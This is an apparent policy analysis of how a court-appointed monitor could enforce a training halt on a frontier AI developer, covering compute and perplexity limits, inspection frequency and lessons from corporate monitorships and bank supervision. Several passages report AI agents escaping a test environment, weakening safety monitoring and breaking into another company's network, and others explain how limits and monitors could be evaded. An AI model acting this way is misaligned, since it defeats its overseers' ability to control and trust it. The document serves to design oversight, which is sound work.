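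OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), made the case for the measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki argues that progress in prediction is the main source of new and surprising abilities, and proposes common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

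*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that, across the 13 models OpenAI had reported, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken nearly three years at the old pace but takes less than five months at the new one. A loss limit that looks generous when a judge signs the order could therefore be close by the time the monitor has settled in.

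On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned the idea into a wider proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The proposal calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't give the first limit, name anyone to check it or set a penalty. Altman and Brockman did report that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment.

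Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss as the limit. The main objection is that loss does not reflect anything done after pretraining, particularly reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a later OpenAI model, o3, scores 149 with roughly the same loss. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier.

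A cap on loss alone would therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and his co-authors think existing pretrained models may be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the cap.

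Kaplan also objects that each developer tests on its own code, so the figures aren't comparable. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Spreading the same total uncertainty over more tokens lowers the average per token, which makes a model look better than it is. Dividing by characters instead would fix the token problem. Both objections apply mostly to an agreement among rivals, because a halt order for one developer only requires comparing the company's new models with its old ones. The monitor could choose a fixed set of unpublished text, keep it from the company's staff, and measure every model on it.

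A company could still game the limit. Larsen and colleagues describe a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity would be infinite on any test that contained one. A monitor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, so Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and to try to bring out abilities that a company has hidden. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance.

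The main rule in a halt order should be a compute limit, because a monitor can apply it before a new model exists. Perplexity and benchmarks are useful as alarms. If a model predicts text much better than anything the company had on the day of the order, someone has probably trained it since then. Flat scores are much weaker evidence that nobody has trained a new model. The monitor should also test unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, and that the one from November scores well above the company's best public model.

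### What evidence to collect

Each ban needs its own evidence, and each kind of evidence has gaps.

| Ban | Main evidence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Power meters; logs from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips | A run in small pieces, or one labelled as customer service |
| Further training | Scheduler logs; storage records showing new weights | Short runs; small add-on files that change a model without a full new copy |
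| Research on better methods | Interviews, code changes, scheduler logs | Ideas on paper; tiny experiments |
| Research by AI agents | Agents' activity logs and permissions | Agents that staff run through outside accounts |
| Moving weights | Storage and network records | Copies made before the order; a drive carried out of the building |
| Moving staff or compute | Payroll, cloud contracts and invoices | Researchers who resign; chips rented by an affiliate |

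Sworn statements support all of these. The order could require named executives to swear each month that the company's list of computing jobs is complete. This would expose them to prosecution if they lied and give them a reason to ask their staff awkward questions. But executives can swear only to what they know, and an AI agent may have started a job that no employee knows about.

Power meter readings of total electricity use are hard to falsify, but they are nearly useless for working out what the chips are doing. A developer with 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, might draw about 140 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip including its share of the servers and cooling. A secret project on 5% of the chips would use 7 megawatts, which could easily be hidden by the normal variation between a busy afternoon and a quiet night. A meter also can't reliably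 distinguish training from serving customers, because in reinforcement learning the chips spend much of their time generating answers, just as they do for the public.

The monitor could combine several records to account for the computing that the company's chips performed. Answering a question takes roughly two FLOP per token for each weight the model uses. If a model uses 200 billion weights and produces 5 trillion tokens a day, serving it takes about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a day. The monitor would subtract that and any registered research from the total, and ask the company to explain the rest. To check that the declared work was real, the monitor could rerun a random sample of recorded requests on a separate machine with the approved weights. Customer bills would help show that the requests came from actual customers, though they wouldn't cover free users.

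These accounts can only be as precise as the measurements. Chips never reach their maximum speed in practice, and a fleet that runs at 42% of it does 5% more computing than one that runs at 40%. If the monitor can't tell those two rates apart, the company can hide the extra computing.

Better instruments would narrow the gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how countries use AI chips. Some rely on security features inside the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others on people, including whistleblowers. The paper cautions that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat. A monitor who starts next month would have to rely mostly on meters, logs and interviews.

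### How often the monitor has to check

The same developer provides a worked example. Suppose each of its 100,000 accelerators can perform 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the fleet performs

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a day.

The whole fleet would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days. A company that gave everything to a secret run would have to cut off its customers, though, so a small hidden share is the more realistic threat. If *L* is the limit in the order, *F* is the fleet's daily computing and *h* is the share that the company can hide, the time until a breach is

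*T* = *L* / (*h* × *F*).

| Limit in the order | Whole fleet | Hidden 5% | Hidden 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 29 days | 19 months | 8 years |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2.9 days | 58 days | 9.5 months |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 7 hours | 5.8 days | 29 days |

Quarterly checks are too infrequent for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, though they look adequate for the old threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. In 90 days a hidden 5% share performs about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the company would have crossed the lower limit a month before the monitor's report.

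The monitor also has to leave time for someone to act. If it takes 14 days to confirm a suspicion and get an order from a judge, the monitor has to find the run within 44 days of its start. If each inspection has a 30% chance of spotting the hidden run, independently of the others, the chance of missing it nine times in a row is 0.7<sup>9</sup>, or about 4%. To be at least 95% sure of catching it in time, the monitor therefore needs nine inspections, or about one every five days.

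These inputs are guesses, and inspections wouldn't really be independent, since a trick that gets past one inspection will probably get past the next. The monitor should vary the dates and methods and check the records for the whole period, because a company that knew the timetable could pause a secret run on inspection days. The limit should also fall over time, because if better methods halve the compute needed for the same result, the company can get it in half the time.

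No inspection schedule works for further training, because 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could be plenty and the hidden 5% share reaches that in under six days, well before the judge has ruled. The order would need to require instruments that report continuously and authorise someone to suspend an unexplained job while the company explains it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also favours continuous assessment over periodic visits, though mainly for checking how developers control their own agents.

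### Who keeps the records

Most of this evidence would normally come from the company's own systems, which is a problem even if everyone at the company is honest. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions. If an agent can do that without being told to, a clean log from the developer is poor evidence that nothing happened.

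Even accurate logs help only if someone understands them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions and broke into another company's systems. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't grasp its significance until an audit in July. Under the 10<sup>25</sup> limit, a delay like that could use up all 58 days. Before the October disclosure, The Next Web observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had discovered their agents' breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection.

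The monitor needs separate meters on the power supply and the network, and a copy of every log entry as the system writes it. The copies should go to storage that neither the company's staff nor its agents can alter. An employee or agent could still falsify an entry before the monitor's system copied it, but the false entry would have to match the power and network readings to go unnoticed.

The order should also treat an unexplained gap in the records as a breach. Otherwise a company that trained a forbidden model would be better off losing its logs than handing them over.

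## Choosing the monitor and settling pay and access

Good instruments are of little use in a halt without a competent monitor to read them, and the company will usually have a say in who is chosen. The company may also pay the monitor, object to requests for documents and lobby for the job to end early. A government therefore has to settle the terms of the appointment before the monitor starts work.

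### The selection procedure

The Justice Department's Criminal Division chooses monitors by a procedure that Galeotti revised in May 2025. After signing an agreement, the company has 20 business days to nominate its candidates and say which one it prefers. Each candidate certifies that they haven't worked for the company in the past two years and have no ties to it. The company promises not to hire the monitor for two years after the job ends. Prosecutors interview the candidates and can ask for more names. Their choice then goes to a standing committee of four officials, one of them an ethics officer, and to the head of the division, who can disagree but can't pick or veto a candidate alone. The deputy attorney general's office makes the final decision.

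These layers of approval followed a scandal. In 2007 Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, chose his old boss, former attorney general John Ashcroft, to monitor Zimmer, a maker of artificial hips and knees. The work was worth between $28 million and $52 million to Ashcroft's firm. In March 2008, Morford's memo gave the choice of monitor to committees, subject to the deputy attorney general's approval.

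The division aims to finish selecting a monitor within 60 business days, or about 12 weeks. It can take longer. In April 2025 the defence contractor RTX still had no monitor under a settlement from the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise* (2025). Even 12 weeks is too long to leave a halt unmonitored. The developer in the last section's example, hiding 5% of its computing, would pass a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 58 days, almost four weeks before the monitor was due. The order should therefore name an interim monitor to serve from the day it takes effect until a permanent one is chosen through the slower procedure. Officials would need a list of vetted people beforehand.

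Disputes over who chooses the monitor, and how, can also delay a settlement. In December 2024 a Texas judge rejected Boeing's plea agreement over two fatal 737 Max crashes. Bloomberg Law reports that the judge cited a term requiring officials to consider diversity when they chose the monitor. The judge also objected to having so little say in the choice. Boeing later got a non-prosecution agreement and hired a compliance consultant instead of a monitor.

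### Eighteen years of changing policy

Morford told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's benefits against its costs. Later officials kept that test but changed the emphasis. In 2018 Brian Benczkowski, who ran the Criminal Division in the first Trump administration, wrote a memo that JD Supra summarised as requiring monitors only when clearly warranted. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, President Biden's deputy attorney general, withdrew any suggestion that the department disfavoured monitors. Covington's *DOJ Toughens Its Stance on Corporate Criminal Enforcement* (2022) explains that Monaco's second memo, in September 2022, still spared many companies a monitor if they reported their own misconduct and cooperated.

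Policy changed less in practice than the memos might suggest. The Criminal Division's next memo told prosecutors to start with no presumption for or against a monitor and to consider ten factors, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Clarifies Monitorship Factors and Monitor Selection Considerations*. But its author, Polite (2023), described its purpose in *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* as much the same as Benczkowski's. Radical Compliance's *DOJ Monitorship Policy Disappears* counts 11 monitors appointed in Trump's first term and seven under Biden. The count seems to leave out some monitors, such as the one at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and an appointment can come months after the settlement. Even so, the Biden administration doesn't appear to have used more monitors, though its written policy was friendlier to them.

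The change in 2025 was much sharper. Prentice and Lynch (2025) reported in *US Justice Department is reviewing corporate monitorships, sources say* that the Justice Department had told monitors to stop work while officials decided whether to keep them, and that companies were pushing to end their monitorships. In a speech that May, *Head of the Criminal Division, Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*, Galeotti said that the value monitors add "is often outweighed by the costs they impose" and promised fewer of them.

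By then two monitorships at the commodities company Glencore had already ended, more than a year early according to Nicodemus (2025). Owen (2026), in *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships*, also lists NatWest, Stericycle and Albemarle among the companies whose oversight ended early. Stericycle is a weak example, because its monitor had certified its compliance programme in May 2024 (Willkie 2025) and the company was only reporting on itself by the time prosecutors dropped the case. The department did keep the monitor at TD Bank, which had failed to stop drug cartels from laundering money. In October 2026 the campaign group Public Citizen counted 205 corporations that had escaped enforcement actions begun under Biden (*Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants*), though most of those actions probably never involved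 a monitor.

The March 2026 policy spares companies a monitor if they report their own crimes and cooperate. If they also fix the problem, they will normally face no charge. According to Paul, Weiss, a company that narrowly misses those conditions can still get a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, without a monitor. Prosecutors keep their discretion in other cases, and the policy doesn't cover certain antitrust violations.

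This is a problem for a halt. Suppose a developer's agent breaks into another company's network, and the developer promptly tells prosecutors and helps them investigate. Even if the break-in was a crime, the developer's disclosure and cooperation would probably spare it a monitor. A civil decree looks more promising. Owen argues that the Criminal Division's complaints about monitors mostly don't apply to civil antitrust cases. Owen writes for a consultancy with an interest in such work, but federal judges did order new oversight of Google while criminal monitorships were disappearing.

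### Lawyers or engineers

Monitors have tended to be lawyers, often former prosecutors. GAO found in 2009 that companies had hired 42 people to monitor 46 agreements, and that 23 of the 42 had once worked for the Justice Department. Some companies valued that experience, while others worried that it would make a monitor less impartial. A former prosecutor is a sensible choice for checking whether a firm has stopped paying bribes, but few could tell whether a computing job on ten thousand chips was serving customers or training a model.

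The government's cases against Google show how hard it is to rebut a technical claim when the other side has most of the engineers. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to break up Google's advertising business (Vaheesan, 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). Google had argued that separating its systems would be next to impossible. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former state enforcement lawyer now at Princeton, said the government hadn't gathered the engineering talent to rebut this (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*). A halted AI developer could make a similar claim about a suspicious job, and a monitor without engineers would have to accept it unchecked.

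Judges have dealt with this problem by appointing committees of technical experts. Microsoft's antitrust settlement, which a federal judge approved in November 2002, created a committee of three software experts. The government chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and its staff, gave them offices at its headquarters and let them read its source code. Members served renewable 30-month terms. The settlement was meant to last five years, but Microsoft was so late in supplying accurate technical documents to rivals that parts of it ran until May 2011, when the committee's work ended.

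Under the settlement, nobody could use the committee's findings as evidence in court, and its members couldn't testify. A halt order shouldn't copy this term. It may have encouraged Microsoft's engineers to speak freely, but it would have forced government lawyers to prove any violation again from other evidence. At a halted AI developer, that could take longer than the forbidden training run.

Google's committee is more relevant because Google is a leading AI developer. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) restricts how Google distributes its search engine and generative AI products, and requires it to share some search data with competitors. The judgment lasts six years, and a technical committee helps carry it out.

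The committee appears to have five members. A standing committee of three selected the last two, the Yale economist Dirk Bergemann and the technology executive CJ Saretto, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*. PYMNTS reports that the required expertise includes software engineering, AI and behavioural science, and that members can see Google's source code and algorithms under confidentiality rules. They advise on how to protect users' privacy when Google shares data, how often it must share, and which competitors qualify, but they have no say over how capable Google makes its AI models.

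Having engineers on the committee hasn't ended the legal dispute, and both sides are appealing while the committee works. Government lawyers asked the appeals court in July 2026 to stop Google from sharing its search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google has since complained to the trial court that the government's proposals go beyond what Mehta ordered, as Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports.

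A similar team to monitor a halt would need engineers who have trained large models, experts in data centres and security, and a lawyer to turn their findings into evidence. Most of those engineers will have worked for the company or one of its rivals, and they may own shares whose value depends on whether the halt continues. PYMNTS reports that Google's committee excludes anyone who recently worked for Google or its competitors. In AI, a long exclusion period would leave mostly academics and people whose knowledge is two years out of date.

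Rivals are also keen to help, and they often know the subject best. *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for the committee, with contributors from DuckDuckGo, a competing search engine, and adMarketplace, a search advertising company. Outsiders like these can reasonably advise on a committee's design, but they shouldn't sit on it. For a halt, excluding people who worked for the company or its rivals in the previous six months, and requiring monitors to sell any shares, would probably leave enough candidates. A two-year ban on joining any AI developer afterwards would protect the monitor's independence better, but the pay would have to make up for it.

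### Apple's fight with its monitor

In July 2013 the federal judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. Cote ordered two years of outside monitoring and in October appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department. Bromwich had little experience of antitrust law and brought in Bernard Nigro, an antitrust lawyer, to help.

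Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour plus a 15% administrative fee, and Nigro charged $1,025 an hour. The first bill, for about two weeks' work, came to $138,432. Apple called the fees excessive. It also objected that Bromwich wanted immediate interviews with senior people, including chief executive Tim Cook and board member Al Gore, although the order gave Apple 90 days to improve its antitrust training before Bromwich reviewed it. Apple had earned about $37 billion in profit that year, so it could afford the bill, and it seems to have cared more about an outsider questioning its executives.

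Cote refused to remove Bromwich in January 2014. The federal appeals court in New York briefly suspended the monitorship, then allowed it to resume in February, but adopted the government's narrow reading of the order. Bromwich could check whether Apple had a suitable antitrust policy and was teaching it to staff, but could not investigate whether those staff were obeying the law.

In May 2015 the appeals court upheld Cote's refusal to disqualify Bromwich. The order had set out a procedure for objecting to the monitor's actions, and Apple had largely failed to use it. But the judges criticised Bromwich for supplying a sworn statement that government lawyers used against Apple. The monitorship ended on schedule that October. The Justice Department concluded that Apple had improved its antitrust programme, though it had never really cooperated with the monitor.

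Apple lost in court, but it tied up its monitor for months of a two-year term and won a limit that would make a halt nearly worthless. If a monitor could review only policies and staff training, an AI developer could adopt a good policy against training new models, hold classes on it, and still train one. The order has to state that the monitor may test whether people are obeying. It should also allow interviews from the first day, because a company under a halt has no staff training programme to finish first.

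### Who pays, and who can dismiss

The company usually pays the monitor, which spares taxpayers but gives the monitor a reason to please the company. In GAO's study, the Justice Department left the company to sign the contract that set the monitor's fees. Under the 2025 rules, prosecutors must approve the cost of each phase before it starts, and the monitor can't exceed that amount without written permission.

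Galeotti also requires the cost to be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime and to the company's profits and size. Tying the budget to the crime's seriousness could leave a monitor overseeing a halt badly short of money. An agent's break-in may have done $50,000 of damage, while the training the monitor is there to prevent could be far more dangerous. It would be better for the company to pay a year's budget in advance into an account the court controls. The monitor would draw on it and publish the totals, and a judge could cut wasteful bills afterwards. The company then couldn't slow an inspection by arguing over an invoice.

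Dismissal matters at least as much as pay. The company shouldn't be able to dismiss the monitor, and the government shouldn't be able to do it alone. Glencore's monitors were appointed as a result of guilty pleas, so prosecutors needed a judge's permission to end the work early, which the judge gave when they asked. A halt order could go further and require a public reason for ending the monitorship, a hearing at which the monitor can speak, and a successor in place before a dismissed monitor leaves.

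The order should also rule out a pause like the one in 2025. A two-month pause in halt monitoring would give the developer in the example time to pass its limit, whereas the same pause in bribery monitoring may let a company's reforms slip a little. At a minimum, metering and log copying should continue while officials decide what to do.

### Settling disputes over access

Companies told GAO that they had concerns about the cost of their monitors and the scope and amount of the monitors' work, but weren't sure what the Justice Department would do about them. GAO recommended that every agreement explain the department's role in disputes. In May 2010 Gary Grindler, then the acting deputy attorney general, added that requirement in a memo that the department still lists among its guidance on monitors.

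A halt would produce more serious disputes, particularly about secrets. The monitor needs to read training code and logs, run the company's models, including unreleased ones, and talk to staff without a manager present. The team could do this on the company's premises, on locked-down machines, and take away only its notes and measurements, so no copy of the weights would need to leave the building. A company can usually withhold its lawyers' confidential advice, as Volkswagen tried to do with its monitor, so a developer might copy its lawyers into every discussion of a doubtful project to keep those discussions from the monitor. An independent lawyer could check whether a document is confidential legal advice without showing it to the monitor.

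Information from outsiders needs protection too. In the Google case, competitors give the technical committee confidential information. Google wanted automatic access to any of it that the committee considered when making a recommendation. Mehta refused in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026), partly because competitors might then stop sharing information. Google's lawyers get the material the committee relied on and can ask for more.

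However, Mehta also ruled that Google may show confidential material to more people if the outsider who supplied it doesn't answer Google's request to do so. This is reasonable when the outsider is a competitor with its own lawyers, but it would be dangerous for a junior researcher who had reported a secret training run and then stopped checking email. In a halt, the company should treat no answer as a refusal, and it should never learn an informant's name without a judge's permission.

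The time Mehta took to decide is also worrying. The two sides reported their disagreement on 1 May and asked for a quick answer. Mehta held a hearing on 5 May, received a second report on 20 May and ruled on 29 May. Four weeks is fast for a complicated lawsuit, but the whole fleet in the earlier example could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days, and a dispute over something as basic as access to logs could easily take as long.

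The company should therefore have to grant access before disputing it. It could object in writing within, say, two days, and a technically trained master could rule within another three, with an appeal to the judge. Meanwhile the monitor would keep the disputed records, and any suspicious job would stay suspended. The company would sometimes lose a few days of legitimate work to a mistaken suspicion, and the judge could compensate it from the monitoring account if the monitor had acted unreasonably.

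Regular reports would stop smaller disagreements from piling up. In a separate case over Google's app store, a federal judge in California asked for monthly reports on a three-year injunction, according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*. Monthly reports are too slow to catch a hidden run, but they would alert a judge to refused interviews, late documents and unpaid bills.

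### What a team would cost

Suppose the monitor employs 40 people, each working 1,800 hours a year at an average of $500 an hour:

40 × 1,800 × $500 = $36 million a year.

Forty people is a smaller team than it sounds. A year has 8,760 hours, so staffing one desk day and night takes almost five people. Four such desks would leave about 20 people for interviews, code review, testing and legal work. The rate may also be too low. It brings in $900,000 a year per person, which has to cover overheads as well as salaries, and Thomas put the earnings of a top AI engineer at about $1 million. At Bromwich's rate, with the administrative fee, the same hours would cost $91 million.

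Glencore paid its two monitors a combined $142 million in 2023 and 2024, according to Bloomberg Law, an average of $35.5 million per monitor per year. The figure in the example is therefore close to what a large company has paid, although the work of Glencore's monitors concerned bribery and market manipulation rather than a continuous watch on its computers.

Leading AI developers now take in tens of billions of dollars a year. For a company that takes in $40 billion, a $36 million fee is 0.09% of revenue, or a little under eight hours of sales. Revenue is a better comparison than profit because the estimate that monitors cost about 2% of net income isn't useful for a developer that spends everything it earns on chips. On these numbers, the fee alone is a poor reason to do without a monitor.

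The fee leaves out several other costs:

- **Computing for tests.** If the monitor needs 1,000 accelerators to rerun requests and test models, and each costs $3 an hour, the bill is another $26 million a year.
- **The company's own work.** Engineers have to install meters, register jobs, answer questions and sit for interviews. Lawyers will attend many of those interviews.
- **The government's work.** Someone has to read the reports and go to court when the company refuses to comply.
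- **The halt itself.** If 30,000 accelerators stand idle, at the same $3 an hour, the company loses the use of computing worth about $790 million a year, before counting the sales that a better model would have brought in.

The halt causes the last of these costs, and the company would bear it under a receiver too. The company will still be tempted to attribute all of them to the monitor.

An argument like this can extend to whether the oversight should continue at all, as it has in Maricopa County, Arizona. A federal judge found in 2013 that sheriff's deputies there had racially profiled Latino drivers, and a court-appointed monitor has overseen reforms at the sheriff's office since 2014. County leaders and the sheriff, Jerry Sheridan, have complained about the cost of complying with the court's orders and want the oversight to end. At a hearing in June 2026, the judge seemed unlikely to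 agree (Sosin, 2026, *Judge seems unlikely to end oversight of Maricopa County Sheriff*).

The two sides disagree about what the oversight has cost. In October 2025 budget analysts working for the monitor examined $226 million that the sheriff's office had attributed to the reforms, and concluded that about $163 million of it was unrelated or lacked proper justification. The monitor and the county each had an obvious interest in their own side's figure. A halt order could avoid some of this dispute by requiring separate accounts from the start, with an accountant whom neither the monitor nor the developer chooses. Otherwise the developer could charge its ordinary security budget to the halt, then tell the judge that the halt had become too expensive to continue.

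## Running a resident team: how bank examiners work and what they have missed

Once a monitor has a budget and a right of access, the team needs a routine. Bank examiners have the longest experience of working inside companies that would prefer not to be supervised. American agencies supervise the largest banks year-round and have more legal power than any corporate monitor, but some of those banks have still got into serious trouble under their supervision.

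### The right to look

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks, including JPMorgan Chase's main bank. It examines them under 12 U.S.C. § 481, which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*. Examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs, as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary, and question its officers under oath. If an affiliate refuses to cooperate, the bank can be fined up to $5,000 a day or lose its charter. If the bank ignores the Comptroller's recommendations for 120 days, the Comptroller may publish the examination report after giving 90 days' notice.

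Banks pay for this supervision through fees that the statute doesn't count as government money, and the Comptroller can set examiners' pay outside the usual civil service scales. A law on AI supervision could copy both provisions, which would make it easier to hire engineers.

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, has similar powers over companies that own banks and over some state-chartered banks.

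### The examiners' year

The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each American banking company with assets of $100 billion or more. Each team writes a plan for the year based on the bank's risks and any unresolved problems from earlier examinations. Much of the work is what the Fed calls continuous monitoring. Examiners meet managers every week, month or quarter, read the reports that managers use to run the bank, and exchange information with other regulators. They can change the plan if something looks odd.

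Examiners also review single subjects, such as a bank's internal audit department. Some of these reviews are "horizontal", which means that examiners ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers. A team at a halted AI developer would find this hard to copy. If only one company is under a halt, its monitor has no second company to compare it with when judging whether, say, a high number of failed computing jobs is normal.

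Once a year the Fed rates each large banking company on its capital, its liquidity (whether it could find enough cash in a crisis) and its governance. The bank itself gets separate ratings from 1 (best) to 5. All these ratings are confidential.

Teams vary widely in size. About eight supervisors covered Silicon Valley Bank while the Fed classed it as a regional bank, and 15 covered it full-time by December 2022. In 2012 JPMorgan had about 65 examiners from the OCC and roughly 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the regional branch of the Fed that oversees Wall Street. That was about one examiner for every 2,500 employees, so most of what the examiners knew about the bank came from the bank's own reports.

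### From a private finding to a public order

Examiners usually begin with a private request and get tougher if the bank doesn't respond. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, describe most of these steps:

| Step | What it requires | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Nothing; it tells managers about a weakness | No |
| Matter requiring attention | A plan and timetable for fixing the problem | No |
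| Matter requiring immediate attention | The same, but urgently | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | Commitments from the bank to its supervisors | Usually not |
| Written agreement or cease-and-desist order | Legally enforceable changes | Yes |
| Fine, or limits on growth, dividends or mergers | Payment, or a smaller business than the owners want | Usually |

A limit on growth can be severe, as it was for Wells Fargo after the Fed capped its assets in 2018. A poor rating can also hurt a bank by stopping it from buying other companies.

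A bank that contests a cease-and-desist order normally gets a hearing 30 to 60 days after the agency files charges. In an emergency, the agency can issue a temporary order without waiting for a hearing. The order takes effect as soon as the bank receives it, and the bank then has ten days to ask a judge to lift it. Halting work at an AI developer would require a power very close to this one, though supervisors seldom use it against a large bank.

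### Whether examiners change what banks do

The best evidence comes from the move of a supervisor's office from Little Rock to Dallas in September 1983. The office belonged to one of the 12 regional Federal Home Loan Banks, which supervised the savings and loan associations, or thrifts, that made many of America's mortgages. It was responsible for Texas, Arkansas and three neighbouring states, and it moved at a few months' notice. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 quit rather than move. Most of the other 11 were clerks or junior assistants, so the division had only two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts.

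Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared federally chartered thrifts in this district with those elsewhere, which followed the same rules but still had their supervisors. Before the move, the share of assets in risky property investments had followed similar trends in the two groups. Afterwards it rose by an average of 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the district that had lost its supervisors, and the gap passed 7 points by the end of 1985. This was dangerous for thrifts whose capital averaged about 3.5% of their assets.

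Texas was also going through an oil boom and bust, which could have produced the same pattern. But Kandrac and Schlusche found the effect when they compared Arkansas with Missouri, neither of which depended much on oil. They didn't find it among similar commercial banks in the district, which had different supervisors.

In early 1986 the other 11 districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations. The staff knew little about the local thrifts, but the thrifts stopped building up risky investments when they arrived. Their work also contributed to more than 500 criminal referrals.

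The thrifts had separate examiners, who checked the books but couldn't demand corrections. The examiners' office lost far fewer people, although examinations still fell by 28%. The staff who left Little Rock were mainly those who could press a thrift's directors to change course, so the episode is partly a test of what happens when inspections continue and nobody follows them up. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), the published version of the study, adds that insolvent thrifts stayed open longer, which made their failures more expensive.

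Hirtle and her co-authors studied a less drastic difference in supervision. Each of the Fed's 12 districts gives extra attention to its biggest banks, so a bank in the top five in its district gets more than an equally large bank that ranks lower in another. The top-five banks get 15% to 50% more supervisory hours, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog. The researchers matched banks of similar size and complexity and found that the share of bad loans was 15% to 25% lower at those with more attention. Those banks were no less profitable and didn't grow significantly more slowly.

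The matching may not have accounted for some other advantage of being a big bank in a small district, and all five researchers in the two studies worked for the Fed, which has an interest in the answer. Still, the thrift result is hard to explain away, and the two studies together are good evidence that banks behave more carefully when supervisors pay attention.

These two studies are weaker evidence that monitors could enforce a halt. Reducing a bank's bad loans by a fifth is a good result for examiners, but a monitor who reduced secret training by only that much would have failed. Neither study tests whether a resident team would catch managers who were determined to hide something.

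### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a large loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to ask for another $100 billion on 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank. The Fed's inspector general, quoted by beSpacific, estimated the cost to the federal deposit insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

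In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a frank review of its own part in the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). Supervisors had 31 open findings at SVB when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Twelve were matters requiring immediate attention, and one of those had been open since June 2020.

Examiners didn't see some of the danger. SVB had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, but examiners rated its handling of that risk satisfactory and never looked at it thoroughly. Their usual measure of stable funding also made SVB look safe, because it didn't account for how quickly customers could withdraw their large, uninsured deposits. Only one of the 31 findings dealt with interest-rate risk, and the Fed issued it less than four months before the collapse. It didn't help that scheduled supervision hours at SVB had fallen by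 more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing fast.

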